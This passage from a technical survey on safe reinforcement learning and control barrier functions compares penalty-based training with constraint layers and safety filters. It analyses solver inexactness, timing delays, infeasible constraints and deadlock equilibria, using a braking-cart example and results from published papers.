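Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues repeated the test on a real drone, with policies trained in a more detailed simulator. Over five flights each, the average return was 263.5 without a penalty, 311.7 with $\beta=1$ and 316.1 with the filter and $\alpha=1$, out of a possible 375. Violations in training were 14.3% with the penalty and 6.3% with the filter. The filter did worse here than in the first experiment, probably because it relied on a rough linear model and on a bound on the model's error that left out the largest errors. They also tried CPO and the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues,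 but neither learned the first, simulated task.

### What penalties do better

A penalty needs only a signal that something bad has happened, not a model of the system or a formula for the feasible set. For example, one cost in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark equals 1 whenever a restricted leg of a simulated robot touches the ground. The simulator can easily detect this contact, but it is much harder to work out which joint torques will lead to it several steps later. Other harms, such as startling a passer-by, might have no formula at all, but a person watching the robot could still count them.

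Penalties also suit limits on a total over an episode. Suppose a robot has 500 units of charge for 1,000 steps. A cap of 0.5 units per step would keep it within its charge, but would also forbid a short sprint that uses 2 units per step. A budget for the whole episode allows the sprint. One of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested adds the remaining budget to the state. A constraint layer could also use the remaining budget, by capping each action's use at that amount.

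A penalized policy needs no extra computation at run time, because the penalty is applied only during training. A robot with a small processor, or one that has to act hundreds of times per second, may not have time to solve an optimization problem for each action.

### Unfamiliar states and early training

A penalty shapes the policy only through the situations that occur in training. Min, Sonar and Azizan (2024), who designed *HardNet*, note that networks trained with soft constraints often violate the constraints slightly even on familiar inputs and have no guarantees on inputs far from the training data.

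Suppose the braking cart was trained at speeds up to 10 m/s and now approaches the wall at 14 m/s. Its stopping distance is 19.6 metres, almost twice the longest in training. A policy trained with a penalty may brake too late. A barrier layer calculates the new stopping distance from its formula, so it starts braking in time.

A constraint layer keeps the cart from hitting the wall only if its stopping-distance formula is right. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, a cart moving at 14 m/s needs 24.5 metres to stop instead of 19.6. A layer that waits until 19.6 metres from the wall to apply full braking lets the cart hit it at about 6 m/s. A penalized policy that trained with brakes of varying strength might have learned to leave more room. A designer can build the same caution into the layer by assuming the weakest brakes, but has to think of it in advance.

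The layer's advantage is clearer from the first training step, because early policies act almost at random. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the system never left its safe region during training with their barrier condition, but often left it under two standard algorithms without protection. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) also keeps the system safe during training, but without correcting any actions. The policy chooses from a fixed list of controllers, each checked in advance to keep the aircraft's tracking error within a safe set. Even a random choice is safe, so the reward contains no safety penalty.

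### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter that makes training safer but slows the robot down at run time could be removed after training. Whether this works depends on what the policy learned while the filter was there.

A policy trained with a filter that corrects its unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them itself. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), an agent trained behind a barrier filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles. When the filter was gradually faded out during training, the agent learned first to reach the goal and then to avoid the obstacles. The table above shows the same dependence on the filter. With a weak penalty on corrections ($\alpha=1$), the drone's return fell from 214 to 31 without the filter. With $\alpha=10$, it didn't fall. But every policy in that study, including those trained with the strongest penalties, broke the limits in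 some tests without the filter.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train policies that don't need the filter afterwards. During training, a barrier filter corrects the robot's velocity with the closed-form rule for a single constraint. The policy also loses reward in two ways, for proposing a velocity that breaks the barrier condition and for the distance between its proposal and the corrected one. They tested the idea on a point robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

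| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward penalty only | n/a | 91.9% |
| Neither | n/a | 51.4% |

Without its filter, the filter-only policy did worse than a policy that had no protection, presumably because it had never experienced a collision. The combination did much better, but its lead over the penalty alone, 92.7% to 91.9%, is only eight layouts in 1,000 and could easily be chance. In this test, nearly all of the benefit that remained without the filter came from the penalty. The filter mattered more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The combination then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts and the penalty alone in 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

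Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7% and eliminated the guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the barrier function that holds while the filter runs, up to an error that shrinks with the simulator's time step. Without the filter, the policy is a network trained with a penalty, and its safety can only be estimated statistically. Partly for this reason, Ju and colleagues keep their safety layer running after training. They also add a loss that teaches the policy to need fewer corrections.

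Yang and colleagues dropped the filter because they wanted to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and a filter that relies on noisy estimates of the robot's position can make bad corrections. They trained the policy in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. They report individual runs and no failure rate, so the results show that a policy can learn to respect a barrier on real hardware but not how often it will fail to.

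## What remains of the guarantee when the solver is inexact or late?

The proof that a barrier layer keeps a system safe requires the action to satisfy the barrier condition at every moment. Many of the layers above use an iterative solver that stops before it reaches the exact answer, so the action can violate the condition slightly. The machine also keeps moving on an old command while the solver runs. For the braking cart, we can calculate both effects, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second does far more harm than a typical solver error.

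### Why stopping early leaves an action outside the limit

Iterative solvers often approach the feasible set from the outside. The simple solver described earlier starts from the raw output $(2,1)$, which exceeds the cap $a_1+a_2\le2$ by 1, and halves the excess at every step. The action is 0.125 over the cap after three steps and about 0.001 over after ten. The excess never reaches zero, so wherever the solver stops, the action has a positive constraint residual, the amount by which it violates the constraint.

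*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) avoids this for equality constraints. Its network outputs only some of the variables, and a completion step computes the others from the equations. Correction steps then reduce any inequality violation by moving the result against the gradient of the squared violation. With a step size $\gamma$ and a single constraint with weights $g$, each correction multiplies the violation by $1-2\gamma\lVert g\rVert^2$. For the cap, a step size of 0.1 leaves 60% of the violation after each correction and 0.6% after the default ten, while a step size above 0.5 makes the violation grow. Something similar may explain why DC3 diverged in training when Grontas and colleagues ran it with default settings on their large benchmark. They had to reduce the step size to $10^{-8}$ before the network learned anything.

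Donti and colleagues note that the corrections are guaranteed to converge for linear constraints, but only in the limit of infinitely many steps. For other constraints, they rely on the network's output already being nearly feasible, so they keep a penalty for violations in the training loss.

In both examples, the residual after a fixed number of steps is a fixed fraction of the violation in the network's raw output, so a designer can bound the residual by bounding that output. If a tanh limits each of two motors to 10 newton-metres and their shared cap is 15, the raw output can exceed the cap by at most 5, and ten halvings reduce this to 0.005. Without the tanh, no fixed number of steps guarantees a particular residual.

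### How far the barrier function can fall

Suppose the returned action misses the barrier condition by at most $\varepsilon$, so that $\dot h\ge-\alpha h-\varepsilon$. Adding the constant $\varepsilon/\alpha$ to $h$ gives a quantity that satisfies the original condition:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(h+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\ge-\alpha\Big(h+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t)\ge-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}+e^{-\alpha t}\Big(h(0)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)$$

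If $h\ge0$ at the start, $h$ therefore never falls below $-\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ m/s and $\alpha=1$ per second, the cart's margin can fall to −0.1 metres. Since $h=d-v^2/10$, the cart can then hit the wall at up to 1 m/s. A residual of 0.001 m/s limits the impact speed to 0.1 m/s. A larger $\alpha$ shrinks the shortfall but makes the cart brake later.

Tightening the constraint by $\varepsilon$ restores the limit. If the layer has to achieve $\dot h\ge-\alpha h+\varepsilon$ and misses by at most $\varepsilon$, the original condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ still holds. Tightening is equivalent to subtracting $\varepsilon/\alpha$ from $h$, which in the cart example moves the wall 10 centimetres towards the cart.

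However, the actuators need spare capacity. Once the cart has used up part of the 10 centimetres, the tightened condition requires the margin to grow, and braking at 5 m/s² can only hold it constant. If the designer instead computes the stopping distance assuming braking at 4.5 m/s², the real brakes can meet the tightened condition at any speed above 0.9 m/s.

The $\varepsilon$ in this bound has the units of $\dot h$, but a solver's tolerance may be in different units. Multiplying a constraint by 1,000 leaves the feasible set unchanged but makes its residual 1,000 times larger. Solvers often rescale constraints to speed up convergence, as Πnet does, so the designer should recompute the residual from the original constraint.

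### The residuals of published layers

Πnet's last operation is a projection onto the plane that represents the equality constraints, so its output always satisfies them and only the inequalities can be violated. Grontas and colleagues accept an answer only if no constraint is off by more than 0.001, and they report that Πnet comfortably meets this threshold on their nonconvex benchmarks. On the small benchmark, its average violation rounds to zero at five decimal places, compared with 0.00005 for cvxpylayers. If these were barrier conditions in metres per second with $\alpha=1$, the threshold would correspond to one millimetre of margin.

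Nonlinear constraints leave larger residuals. *HardNet++* linearizes the constraints at the current point, applies a correction like *HardNet*'s, and repeats. The plain correction can get stuck because it moves only parallel to the boundaries of limits that already hold. A damping term loosens this restriction, but it also prevents any step from removing the violation completely. With the paper's damping constant of 0.3, each step on the cap $a_1+a_2\le2$ would leave 13% of the violation. The convergence proof assumes smoothness and that the total violation has no flat spots outside the feasible set.

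The test was to plan ten steps ahead for a simulated wheeled robot near an elliptical obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The layer ran 500 iterations for each plan. The table shows the residuals over 100 starting points, beside those of a tuned DC3 and a network trained only with a penalty:

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion, average | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0085 |
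| Equations of motion, worst | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Speed and turning limits, worst | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Obstacle, average | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Obstacle, worst | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |

If the units are metres, the worst obstacle residual puts the robot up to 4 millimetres inside the obstacle with HardNet++ and up to 5 centimetres with DC3. DC3's worst case was also worse than the penalty method's. But DC3 satisfies the equations of motion exactly, while a HardNet++ plan can contain a position that the robot would not reach with the planned controls. The worst cases are the relevant rows for a safety argument. The averages look much better, partly because they include many limits that a given plan never comes near.

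*FSNet* (2025) also starts from the network's prediction and minimizes a measure of the total violation without constraints on the search. It reports negligible violations on convex and nonconvex problems, including some that don't meet the assumptions of its convergence proof. Whether a residual is negligible for a controller depends on $\alpha$ and the units of the constraint.

### What inexact solutions do to training

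Implicit differentiation treats the solver's last values as the exact solution, which can produce a gradient with the wrong sign. After three steps of the simple solver, the multiplier is 0.4375 and the action is 0.125 over the cap. With these values, the complementary slackness equation from the KKT system becomes

$$0.4375\,(da_1+da_2)+0.125\,d\lambda=0$$

For a change of $(1,1)$ in the raw output, solving the system gives a change of $(-0.167,\,-0.167)$ in the action. The exact projection doesn't change, while the three-step solver's output changes by $(0.125,\,0.125)$. If the solver stops after one step, the system has no solution. After ten steps the spurious change is only about −0.001, so the remedy is to run the solver longer in training or accept a slightly wrong gradient. Πnet also uses the values from its last round in place of the converged ones.

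DC3 and HardNet++ differentiate through the solver steps that they ran, so their gradient matches the action that the machine receives. The gradient therefore includes the effect of any excess that the solver fails to remove. With three steps, an eighth of any increase in the proposed excess remains in the action. If more power brings more reward, the policy can learn to propose larger and larger excesses, an incentive that an exact layer would not create.

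DC3's penalty discourages this, but the penalty has a weight, which constraint layers were supposed to make unnecessary. Grontas and colleagues tried to improve DC3 by lowering that weight from 10 to 2 and, separately, by raising the number of corrections from 10 to 50. The extra corrections increased the time for one small problem from 1.9 to 8 milliseconds. They concluded that DC3's settings can't be tuned independently.

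### When the answer arrives late

At ten metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the cart needs full braking at once. If the solver takes 50 milliseconds and the cart coasts in the meantime, it covers half a metre and hits the wall at $\sqrt{100-2\cdot5\cdot9.5}\approx2.2$ m/s. Other delays work the same way:

| Delay | Distance lost | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1 cm | 0.3 m/s |
| 10 ms | 10 cm | 1.0 m/s |
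| 50 ms | 50 cm | 2.2 m/s |
| 100 ms | 1 m | 3.2 m/s |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so a solver ten times faster reduces it only to about a third. If the designer knows the longest possible delay $\tau$, adding $v\tau$ to the stopping distance prevents the impact. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the cart would have to start full braking at 10.5 metres.

The longest solution time therefore matters more than the typical one, and it can be much longer. On problems with 1,000 variables, Grontas and colleagues measured a median time of 60 milliseconds and a maximum of 950 milliseconds for a conventional solver that reused earlier calculations.

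Capping the number of iterations keeps the solver on time, but a solve that would have finished late returns an inexact answer instead. In *EIQP*, Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) call guaranteeing execution time this way "cheating", because the cap doesn't ensure that every returned answer is equally accurate.

### Limits checked only at sampling instants

Even when the solver is exact and on time, the guarantee has a gap between samples. A digital controller holds each action until the next sample, but the layer enforces the barrier condition only for the state at the sampling instant. The held action may violate the condition as the state changes.

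With $\alpha=5$, the largest allowed acceleration for the cart at 12 metres and 10 m/s is zero, so it may coast. If the next sample comes a quarter of a second later, the cart is at 9.5 metres and can no longer stop in time. While the cart coasts, its margin falls from $h$ to $h(1-\alpha T)$ over a sampling period $T$, so $\alpha T$ has to stay below 1.

Fast sampling doesn't prevent every violation. Suppose the cart is at rest one millimetre from the wall. The barrier condition doesn't restrict a cart at rest, so it permits 5 m/s² towards the wall, and the cart hits it after 20 milliseconds. In continuous time, this problem exists only when the cart is touching the wall. With a sampling period of 50 milliseconds, it extends to every resting position within 12.5 millimetres of the wall.

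The bound derived above covers sampling too. If $\dot h+\alpha h$ can fall by at most $M$ per second while the controller holds an action, it falls by at most $MT$ before the next sample, $T$ seconds later, so we can set $\varepsilon=MT$. For the cart at speeds up to 10 m/s, with $\alpha=1$, $M$ is about 30 m/s². Sampling 100 times a second requires a margin of 30 centimetres, and sampling 1,000 times a second requires 3 centimetres. This is more than the cart usually needs, because the worst case is full acceleration at top speed.

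### A solver with a fixed number of iterations

Wu and colleagues designed EIQP, an interior-point solver for convex quadratic programs that always runs the same number of iterations for a problem of a given size. If $n$ is the number of variables and constraints together and $\delta$ is the required accuracy, the number is

$$\left\lceil\frac{\log\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{-\log\big(1-0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}\big)}\right\rceil$$

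For $\delta=10^{-6}$, this gives 122 iterations when $n=10$ and 438 when $n=100$. Ordinary interior-point solvers usually finish in fewer than 50, but there is no proof that they always will. EIQP runs the full number of iterations every time, even on easy problems.

The result is fast enough for small problems. On a cruise-control task with one barrier condition, EIQP took 0.065 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer, with a standard deviation of 0.008. MATLAB's two standard solvers took about 0.3 and 0.36 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.2. Wu and colleagues also used EIQP to plan several steps ahead for a model of an F-16 aircraft, which needed a new command every 50 milliseconds:

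| Steps planned ahead | Time | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

The longer plans violated constraints even with the accuracy $\delta$ set to $10^{-8}$. The paper explains that longer plans make the problem numerically ill-conditioned, so the solver needs a still smaller $\delta$ and therefore more time. A proof that the solver finishes therefore does not guarantee a small residual in the original constraints. The plan length chosen was ten steps.

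### Exact answers in a limited number of steps

Some problems have enough structure for an algorithm to find the exact solution in a finite number of steps. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) covers problems with a single barrier condition, a separate range for each actuator, and an objective that weights each actuator's change separately.

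Suppose two motors can each deliver between 0 and 2 newton-metres, their total may not exceed 1, and the network proposes $(2,\,0.5)$. Projecting onto the cap alone gives $(1.25,\,-0.25)$, which is outside the second motor's range. Clipping the second motor to zero gives a total of 1.25, which breaks the cap again. The algorithm instead lowers both torques together until the second motor reaches zero, at $(1.5,\,0)$, and then lowers the first alone to $(1,\,0)$, the nearest allowed action.

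A breakpoint is a point where an actuator reaches or leaves its limit. Each actuator can leave one end of its range once and reach the other end once, so $n$ actuators have at most $2n$ breakpoints, or $n$ if the proposal was already within every range. The algorithm first checks whether any solution exists by adding up the most that each actuator could contribute to the barrier condition.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the algorithm on 2,560 random problems. With 32 actuators, it took a median of 0.054 milliseconds in MATLAB, about a tenth of the time the two standard solvers took, and never encountered more than 39 breakpoints. It solved all 1,920 problems that had a solution. MATLAB's interior-point solver failed on seven of them, all in cases where the actuators were at the limit of what they could do, as they are for the cart at ten metres.

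Rounding produced the largest residual, about $6\times10^{-12}$. This is too small to matter physically, but it means that a computed residual of zero doesn't quite prove that the constraint holds. Autenrieb and colleagues suggest recomputing the residual with interval arithmetic, which rounds every operation in the unfavourable direction, and accepting the action only if the result is nonnegative.

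A bound on the number of operations gives a bound on time only after someone analyses the compiled program on the actual processor. In a flight simulation, the filter kept an aircraft's angle of attack below 0.24 radians at every recorded sample, while the unfiltered controller reached 0.41, but these results do not guarantee that the angle stayed below 0.24 between samples.

### Checking that a closed-form answer is exact

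The breakpoint algorithm doesn't cover the multiple barrier conditions that come with several obstacles. For this case, Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, uses a formula that moves the proposed action to the nearest point where all the limits it violates hold with equality, then checks the result. That point is the true projection if and only if it breaks no other limit and every multiplier is nonnegative.

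The first check catches unsafe answers, such as the earlier $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which meets the cap $a_1+a_2\le2$ but breaks $a_2\ge1$. The second catches negative multipliers, which indicate a correction that is larger than necessary but not unsafe. For example, under the limits $a_1+a_2\le2$ and $a_1\le1$, the output $(1.5,\,2.5)$ violates both, and the formula returns $(1,1)$ with one negative multiplier. This action is allowed, but $(0.5,\,1.5)$ is also allowed and is closer to the output.

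If either check fails, Goel's method tries the combinations of limits that could determine the answer, one by one, until one passes both checks. The result is exact if a solution exists, but a robot with six joints and twenty limits has up to 60,460 combinations to try.

In a simulation with two obstacles, the method averaged 0.017 milliseconds per step and a standard solver averaged 0.66. Their slowest steps took 3.8 and 20 milliseconds, respectively. The simulation's time step was 5 milliseconds, so the standard solver would have missed at least one deadline in real time. Their answers never differed by more than $10^{-7}$. The formula failed its check during part of the run, but always because of a negative multiplier, so its answers would still have been safe.

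### Warm starts and fallback actions

Successive states of a machine are usually similar, so a solver can start from the previous solution. If the simple solver starts from a multiplier of 0.45 instead of 0, three steps leave an excess of 0.0125 instead of 0.125. Similarly, reusing calculations cut the conventional solver's median time on the small convex benchmark of Grontas and colleagues from 1.9 to 0.6 milliseconds.

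A warm start relies on the problem having changed little, which is least true when an obstacle suddenly appears. On the large benchmark, warm starting lowered the median solve time from 666 to 60 milliseconds but raised the longest from 708 to 950. The starting point also has to be good. Donti and colleagues started conventional solvers from the output of a network trained with a penalty, and it didn't help because the output was too far from feasible.

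The controller still needs an action it can apply without solving anything, and holding the previous command is often a good choice. With $\alpha=1$, a cart at 10.1 metres and 10 m/s is already braking at 4.95 m/s². If the next answer is 50 milliseconds late, the cart's margin shrinks by 5 millimetres if it keeps braking and by 50 centimetres if it coasts. But the previous command doesn't account for a new obstacle.

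Autenrieb and colleagues suggest using the action that raises the barrier function fastest as a fallback, which for the cart is full braking. Finding it takes one comparison per actuator, so a controller can compute it before the solver starts. At the deadline, the controller checks the solver's answer against the original constraints and applies the fallback if the answer is missing or fails the check. The method assumes that the fallback also satisfies every other limit, which is easy to ensure for a cart approaching a single wall but harder for a car with traffic behind it.

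## What happens when constraints conflict or block the task?

Every layer described so far needs at least one allowed action. Suppose the braking cart is 7 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. Stopping in time requires braking at 7.1 m/s², but its brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². With $\alpha=1$, the barrier condition requires an acceleration of −6.5 m/s² or lower, while the actuators can't go below −5 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both limits, so the quadratic program is infeasible and the layer has no nearest allowed action to return.

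The outcome depends on the software. A conventional solver usually reports a failure, although some solvers also fail on problems that have a solution, as the timing tests showed. A layer that runs a fixed number of iterations returns its last value, so the controller has to check the constraint residual to detect the failure.

### How a controller runs out of allowed actions

A barrier function that ignores actuator limits can lead the cart into this situation. The high-order chain from earlier, with $p_1=p_2=1$, limits the acceleration to $d-2v$, so at 20 m/s the cart may coast until it is 40 metres from the wall. It needs all 40 metres to stop, so it should brake fully from there. The chain instead raises the required braking gradually from zero. After 0.36 seconds, the requirement exceeds the cart's maximum of 5 m/s², but by then the cart is 33 metres from the wall and needs 36 to stop.

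The proof of forward invariance doesn't apply here because it assumes that some permitted action always satisfies the barrier condition, and the chain violates this assumption at high speeds.

Two valid barriers can also conflict. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the wall's barrier requires the cart to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If a lorry is following so closely that a second barrier limits braking to 2 m/s², no action satisfies both. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for a program with several barriers to remain feasible.

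Finally, the system may start outside its safe set, for example because a sensor detected the wall late. The barrier condition then requires the margin $h$ to grow, which brings the system back if the actuators are strong enough. At 7 metres the cart's margin is −3 metres, and full braking can only keep it at that value.

### Relaxing the constraint with a slack variable

The usual repair is a slack variable $\delta$, which lets the program break the constraint at a price:

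$$\min_{a\in\mathcal U,\;\delta\ge0}\;(a-z)^2+M\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\alpha h-\delta$$

This program always has a solution because $\delta$ can be as large as necessary. At 7 metres, with $M=100$, it returns full braking and $\delta=3$ m/s. This is the best available action, but the cart still hits the wall at 5.5 m/s.

The program also uses slack when none is needed. At 15 metres, with a raw output of 2 m/s², the hard version returns −2.5, while the version with slack returns −1.6 for $M=1$ and −2.489 for $M=100$. A larger $M$ narrows the gap but never closes it, because the squared penalty on a very small violation is almost zero. Using a penalty of $M\delta$ instead of $M\delta^2$ removes this problem when $M$ is large enough, which here means above 4.5. The necessary weight depends on the state, however, and for a cart at the edge of its safe set at 1 m/s with the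 same raw output, it must be above 70.

Slack makes the barrier condition a soft constraint, so the layer guarantees the condition only in states where $\delta$ is zero. The earlier bound on how far $h$ can fall doesn't apply either, because it needs a limit on the violation and $\delta$ has none. A designer who uses slack should at least record $\delta$, since a positive value means the controller has left the conditions of its guarantee.

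It is safer to relax the task than the safety constraints. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that keeps every barrier hard and relaxes only the requirement that a Lyapunov function fall at a chosen rate, so the system may approach its target more slowly or not at all. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (Lin, Chong and Murguia, 2025) notes that in the original version of this program, no penalty weight guarantees that the system settles at the target. Relaxing the task also doesn't make the program feasible if the barriers conflict with each other or with the actuator limits.

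### Barriers designed for limited actuators

The alternative is to show in advance that the feasible set is never empty. The stopping-distance formula does this for the cart because it starts from the strength of the brakes. The high-order chain can do the same if its first link is nonlinear. Replacing $p_1d$ with $\sqrt{10d}$ gives

$$\psi_1=-v+\sqrt{10\,d}$$

which is non-negative exactly when $d\ge v^2/10$. Garg and colleagues cover a general version, input-constrained control barrier functions, which extend the high-order construction to actuators with limits. Designing one requires known dynamics and known actuator limits, and somebody has to verify the condition over the entire safe set.

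Optimal-decay barriers relax the condition in a way that fades out at the edge of the safe set. The program chooses a factor $\omega$ along with the action, pays a penalty for moving $\omega$ away from 1, and enforces

$$\dot h\ge-\omega\,\alpha h$$

In the example with the lorry, $h$ is 5 metres and the wall's limit is $-5+2.5\,\omega$. Raising $\omega$ to 1.2 moves the limit to −2, so the cart can satisfy both barriers. Like BarrierNet's learned constant, $\omega$ drops out at $h=0$, so the cart still can't cross the edge, whereas ordinary slack would let it. But if the lorry is still there when the cart reaches the edge, the cart has to brake at 5 and may brake at no more than 2, so no value of $\omega$ helps.

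So the method still needs a barrier that is valid for the actual actuators, and several barriers must be compatible with one another at the edge. Zhao and colleagues, whose network learns a factor like $\omega$, state both assumptions. In their experiment with a point robot, the extra variable helped mostly when the constant was badly chosen. With a fixed constant of 0.1, the robot stayed safe but never reached its goal. With an optimal-decay program that started from the same constant, the robot reached its goal, and the departure from the reference controller's commands fell from 1,095 to 574. With a constant of 10, the two programs gave almost identical results.

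### Proofs by sums of squares

A computer can carry out some of these checks if the dynamics and the barrier function are polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative, and a convex program can decide whether a given polynomial has that form. For the cart,

$$d=h+\frac{v^2}{10}$$

The last term is a square, so $d$ can't be negative where $h\ge0$. This proves that the safe set keeps the cart off the wall. For larger systems, the program searches for the terms that make such an identity hold.

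Lin and colleagues use this technique to replace the constant $\alpha$ with a non-negative function of the state. They prove that the resulting quadratic program keeps the system in the safe set and makes the target locally stable. They assume an existing barrier function and Lyapunov function, a nominal controller that already stabilizes the system, and, for the search, polynomial dynamics. Their definition also puts no limits on the input, which is a serious limitation here. A cart 7 metres from the wall would pass their test because unlimited brakes can stop it.

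### Feasibility from a finite training set

Differentiable predictive control trains a policy offline by simulating it with a differentiable model for many steps and backpropagating the total cost, including penalties for constraint violations. It has no constraint layer at run time. This training normally gives only soft constraints, but Wu and Drgoňa (2026) prove in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* that a finite number of training trajectories can be enough for a hard guarantee.

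Their condition for one time step is

$$r_{k+1}=h(s_{k+1})-(1-\eta)\,h(s_k)>0$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which is a barrier condition for discrete time. Suppose the trained policy satisfies it with a margin $r$ at some state. If a change of one unit in the state can change $r$ by at most $L$, the policy also satisfies the condition everywhere within a distance $r/L$. Each training trajectory therefore certifies a ball around each of its states. Because the set of reachable safe states is closed and bounded, finitely many such balls can cover it, and a policy whose balls do cover it never breaks the constraint.

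The theorem has several conditions:

- The dynamics, the barrier function and the policy must all have bounded rates of change.
- Every safe starting state must have some control sequence that satisfies the condition.
- After training, the slack at every step of every training trajectory must be exactly zero.
- The balls must cover the reachable safe states at every time step.

With the second condition, Wu and Drgoňa assume that the task is feasible, and they prove that it remains feasible with the network. As with the sampling method of Strong and colleagues, the strict inequality rules out the cart's largest safe set, and Wu and Drgoňa recommend a safety margin for such cases.

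The paper describes the theorem as an existence result, and the theorem doesn't give a practical method for choosing the training data. More trajectories add more balls, but retraining on them also changes the policy, and the argument that violations can only decrease depends on the assumption that the old margins survive. In simulation, a policy for an unstable system with two state variables brought 96.4% of 1,000 test runs to the target after training on 50 starting states, while the rest diverged. After training on 100 starting states, all test runs reached the target.

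For a linearized quadcopter model with 12 state variables, 16 starting states were enough to stabilize all 2,000 test flights. The 16 balls probably didn't cover the safe set at each time step. By volume alone, covering a 12-dimensional cube of side 1 with 16 balls would require a radius of at least 0.77. The test flights are good statistical evidence of stability, consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%, but they don't show that the theorem's conditions held.

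### Safe, but stuck in front of an obstacle

Even when allowed actions always exist, they may not accomplish anything. A cart parked far from the wall satisfies its barrier condition forever.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, give a simple example of a robot that stops for no good reason. The robot moves in a plane and its controller sets its velocity directly. The target is at $(0,0)$, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$. The controller tries to reduce the Lyapunov function

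$$V=\tfrac12\big(6x_1^2+x_2^2\big)$$

so a sideways error counts six times as much as an error in the other direction.

At $(0,4.5)$, the robot touches the top of the obstacle, and the target is directly below, on the other side. Reducing $V$ means moving straight down, but the barrier condition forbids any downward motion. The nearest allowed velocity is zero, so the robot stops.

A small nudge does not free the robot. If the robot is a small distance $\varepsilon$ to the right of the top, the controller pulls it back to the left with strength $6\varepsilon$, while the downward pull of 4.5 pushes it outwards along the sloping surface with strength $4.5\,\varepsilon/1.5=3\varepsilon$. The inward pull is stronger, so the robot returns to the top. The top is therefore an asymptotically stable equilibrium, a stopping point to which the system returns after small disturbances. In the simulations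 of Reis and colleagues, even a robot that started at $(4,4)$ failed to reach the target.

With equal weights for both directions, the inward pull is only $\varepsilon$, and the robot slides around the obstacle. The top is still a stopping point, but it is unstable, so any disturbance frees the robot.

### Why tuning the barrier does not help

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies exactly where a filter can stop a system that would otherwise reach its target. These points lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the uncorrected motion. Their location doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or on which barrier function describes the set. Raising $\alpha$ lets a robot approach an obstacle faster but leaves the stopping point in place.

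They also show that for systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, the number of such points is odd, so there is always at least one. With the 6-to-1 weighting above there are three: a stable point at the top and one unstable point about 66 degrees to each side. With equal weights there is only one, at the top, and it is unstable. The best a designer can achieve in this setting is a single unstable point. This is impossible for some non-convex obstacles, and Mestres and colleagues give an example in which every stabilizing controller has a stable stopping point.

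A filter can also send a system into endless cycles or let its state grow without limit. In two dimensions, there is a known way to choose the filter's parameters to prevent both.

### Getting past the obstacle

Training the controller together with its filter can remove the stable stopping point. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports a test with one circular obstacle in which the initial controller got stuck from a whole region of starting positions. After training, every plotted trajectory reached the target, and the paths suggested that one unstable stopping point remained. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with several obstacles. A network trained with a penalty headed into a gap between two obstacles, and a filter added afterwards intervened too late to keep it from getting stuck. A network trained with the layer built in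 learned to avoid the gap.

Other methods change the program. Reis and colleagues add a barrier condition that makes the Lyapunov function rotate as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the target never points straight into the obstacle. They prove that no stopping points remain on the boundary if the barrier function is convex and the actuators can push the state in every direction. In their simulations, all the robots that had been stuck reached the target. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to choose the program's parameter so that the unwanted stopping points disappear or lie close to the target.

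Some methods of resolving deadlocks weaken the safety constraint. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) warns that one published method modifies the barrier condition, which can let the system leave the safe set if it is stuck on the boundary. According to Mestres and colleagues, a plain filter creates deadlocks only on this boundary.

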